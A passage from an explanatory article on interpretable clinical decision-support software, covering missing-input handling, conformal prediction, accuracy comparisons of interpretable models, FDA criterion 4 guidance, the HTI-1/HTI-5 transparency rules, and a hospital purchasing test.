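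After a failure, a reviewer could see whether the model had misread the X-ray or had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. But the score for "bone spurs" may also reflect something else, such as the type of X-ray machine. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that such models can encode extra details about the input in their concept scores. The list of concepts is also fixed in advance, so in a case of lung infection, a model that reads ten findings from a chest X-ray could not account for a prescription from another clinic.

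**Retrieval with checkable sources** suits language models. The software finds passages in guidelines and shows them next to its advice, but a passage may support the advice without having produced it. A more useful version would mark each of the guideline's conditions as met, not met or unknown for this patient. The woman's clinician would then have seen "no related antibiotic recently: unknown", provided the software hadn't cut off the sentence containing that condition.

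**Stated uncertainty** can mean several things. The 80% expresses uncertainty, but it does not distinguish a patient with a complete record from one whose record is full of gaps. Some systems also abstain when uncertainty is high. A common method is conformal prediction. The developer takes, for example, 999 past patients whom the model did not see in training, ranks the probabilities that the model gave to their real outcomes, and finds the 900th highest. Suppose it is 25%. For a new patient, the software lists every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. If the list includes both recovery and failure, the software abstains.

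If new patients resemble the old ones, the list will contain the true outcome for at least 90% of them on average. For the woman on A, recovery has a surprise of 0.20 and failure 0.80, so the software would have listed only recovery, which was wrong. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average across all patients. The list could be right for only 50% of the one in ten patients who had recently taken an antibiotic and 94.4% of the rest, and still be right for 90% overall.

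A simpler rule would have worked better for her. Before showing a recommendation, the software can fill in each important blank with each plausible answer and rerun the model. If the recommendation changes, the software should ask for the missing fact. This is the same replay the engineer ran, but done before treatment, and it works equally well with opaque and interpretable models.

### How much accuracy interpretability costs

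On ordinary patient records, choosing a model whose workings people can inspect usually causes only a small measured loss of accuracy. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited the pneumonia problem using data on 14,199 patients. Their additive model, which included pairs of inputs, ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 85.8% of the time. A random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, did so 84.6% of the time, and plain logistic regression 84.3%. The additive model also contained the asthma rule, but the researchers could see it and remove it.

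In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it did better in the other 137, where the risk was higher. Logistic regression with dozens of inputs can be hard to interpret, so this is evidence about simple models more than about interpretable ones.

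More recent studies have tested newer methods. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets, not all of them medical. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For images, Wienholt and colleagues' network, which scores 64 squares of an image separately, ranked chest X-rays correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a conventional network.

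That is a difference of about one pair of X-rays in 1,000. A hospital shouldn't assume the difference would be as small for its own task, because researchers who develop an interpretable model have a reason to publish the comparisons in which it does well. The Wienholt network is also interpretable only in a limited sense, because it doesn't show what it detected in each square. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can take in a free-text medical history and discuss it the way a language model does. For that kind of product, no interpretable model meets Rudin's condition of equal performance, so the hospital has to rely on testing, logs and replays.

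These studies all measure prediction, so they don't show how many more patients recover when clinicians choose treatments with one kind of model rather than the other. London's argument about avoidable deaths would need that evidence.

### The FDA's test of reviewable advice

US law also includes a demand for explanation. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical decision support software has not counted as a medical device, and the FDA doesn't review it before sale. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines, and support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Lawyers call this last condition criterion 4.

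The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. To satisfy criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, and how good the data must be
- how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on what data
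- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The last item would have mattered most to the woman. Software that silently changed her blank field to "none" would have violated the recommendation, and a grey line that the clinician had to scroll down to see would have been a poor way to follow it. The FDA also says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". It evidently considers antibiotic history an ordinary input, since one of its examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic exposure.

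That example comes from a relaxation of the FDA's rules. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to list options to stay outside the FDA's control, but the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. For the woman's clinician, a screen that showed only "A" would have been worse than one that showed 80% and 70%, because it would have hidden a close alternative.

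Advice for time-critical decisions can't meet criterion 4, because the FDA thinks a clinician wouldn't have time to review it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The term surely covers choosing the first antibiotic for a patient with septic shock, but probably not choosing tablets in a clinic.

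If software fails criterion 4, the FDA regulates it as a device. Software that passes may reach the hospital without any government check of its accuracy, on the theory that clinicians will check it themselves. But in the experiments described earlier, clinicians who saw the software's reasons often accepted its errors anyway. The guidance calls for a summary of the method but doesn't require an interpretable model. It also isn't binding, and developers can try to satisfy the criterion in other ways. So when a vendor claims its product is "non-device" software, a hospital learns very little about whether anyone could explain a failure.

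### Transparency rules for health records

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, also applies to prediction models in certified electronic records until 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued the rule and runs a voluntary certification programme that nearly all US hospitals depend on. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 "source attributes" that developers must disclose under the rule. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

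ONC has now abolished them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October and known as HTI-5. The rule presents the change as a way to reduce burdens on developers. According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it removes the source attributes, users' right to see and modify them, and the duty to manage the risks of prediction models. One of ONC's reasons was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users.

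That is believable, but it is a weak reason to abolish the disclosures. A doctor with ten minutes per patient was never likely to read about training data. The people who need the label are those who choose the software or investigate it after a failure. Even so, the label would not have saved the woman, because a description of the product can't show what is missing from one patient's record.

A less prominent change in HTI-5 is more relevant to her case. Certified record systems must still be able to reconcile a patient's medication list with one from another clinic, but ONC dropped the requirement to display both lists at the same time. If the other clinic's list had reached the woman's clinic, showing the two side by side would have made the extra antibiotic hard to miss.

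The rule lets vendors keep all these features. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, because many of the abandoned requirements will now depend on what customers negotiate. Some commenters on the proposal feared that vendors would charge hospitals extra for the same functions.

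### A purchasing test

A hospital can turn the woman's case into a test for any product it is considering. Staff create an invented patient with her age, kidney function and infection. They run the software with the antibiotic field blank, then with "none", and then with a related antibiotic two weeks ago. If the software gives 80% and 70% for the blank and for "none", and 50% and 80% for the recent antibiotic, it has an input for the missing fact and treats silence as a "no". If all three results are the same, it probably has no such input. The hospital then looks at what the clinician would have seen and what the system would have stored:

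| Item | Before treatment | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason, "reduced kidney function" | Reveals nothing about antibiotics | Reveals nothing about antibiotics |
| Feature attribution without the antibiotic input | Reveals nothing about antibiotics | Reveals nothing about antibiotics |
| List of inputs with "recent antibiotics: none" | Gives the clinician a statement to check, but may reassure | Shows what the model assumed |
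| "Antibiotic history unavailable" beside the scores | Reveals the gap | Proves that the clinician could see the gap |
| Scores for both possible answers | Reveals the gap and that it could reverse the choice | Shows how much the gap mattered |
| Pharmacy dispensing records | Reveal the prescription itself, if they are up to date | Confirm the date and the drug |
| Stored inputs and software version | Nothing | Allow a replay |
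| Clinician's provisional choice | Nothing | Shows whether the advice changed the decision |

If the clinician asked and the woman said she had taken no antibiotics, only the pharmacy records could have revealed the one she took. In the United States, a clinic's software can request these records through networks such as Surescripts, which collect them from pharmacies and insurers. The other displays can only prompt the clinician to ask, and the answer depends on the patient's memory.

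The hospital can estimate how many failures a prompt would prevent. Suppose 1,000 patients have a blank antibiotic field and would all get A. If one in ten recently took a related drug, 100 of them have a 50% chance of failure on A and a 20% chance on B. If the prompt leads clinicians to ask everyone, and 60 of the 100 remember, switching those 60 to B would prevent about 18 failures. At half a minute per question, that is about 28 minutes of clinicians' time for each failure prevented. If pharmacy records identified 90 of the 100, switching them would prevent 27. A new model would have to be much more accurate to prevent as many, and the hospital could use the prompt with any model.

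If the software warned about every blank among 48 inputs, clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings, and it would be little better than software that gave none. It should warn only about blanks that could reverse the recommendation, which also fits the FDA's advice to avoid overload and put the most relevant information first. The hospital can check this by repeating the test with about 20 invented patients, some missing a crucial fact and others missing only trivial ones, to see whether the software flags only the first group.

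The items that help only after a failure still belong in the contract, as does Rudin's request for the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. If a vendor refuses to display missing inputs, the hospital may be able to add a compulsory question about recent antibiotics to its own prescribing form. But a busy clinician can click "no" without asking, so the hospital should periodically compare the answers with pharmacy records. If pharmacy records show recent antibiotics for 10% of patients and the forms show them for 2%, either clinicians aren't asking or patients aren't remembering, and the model is still receiving wrong information.
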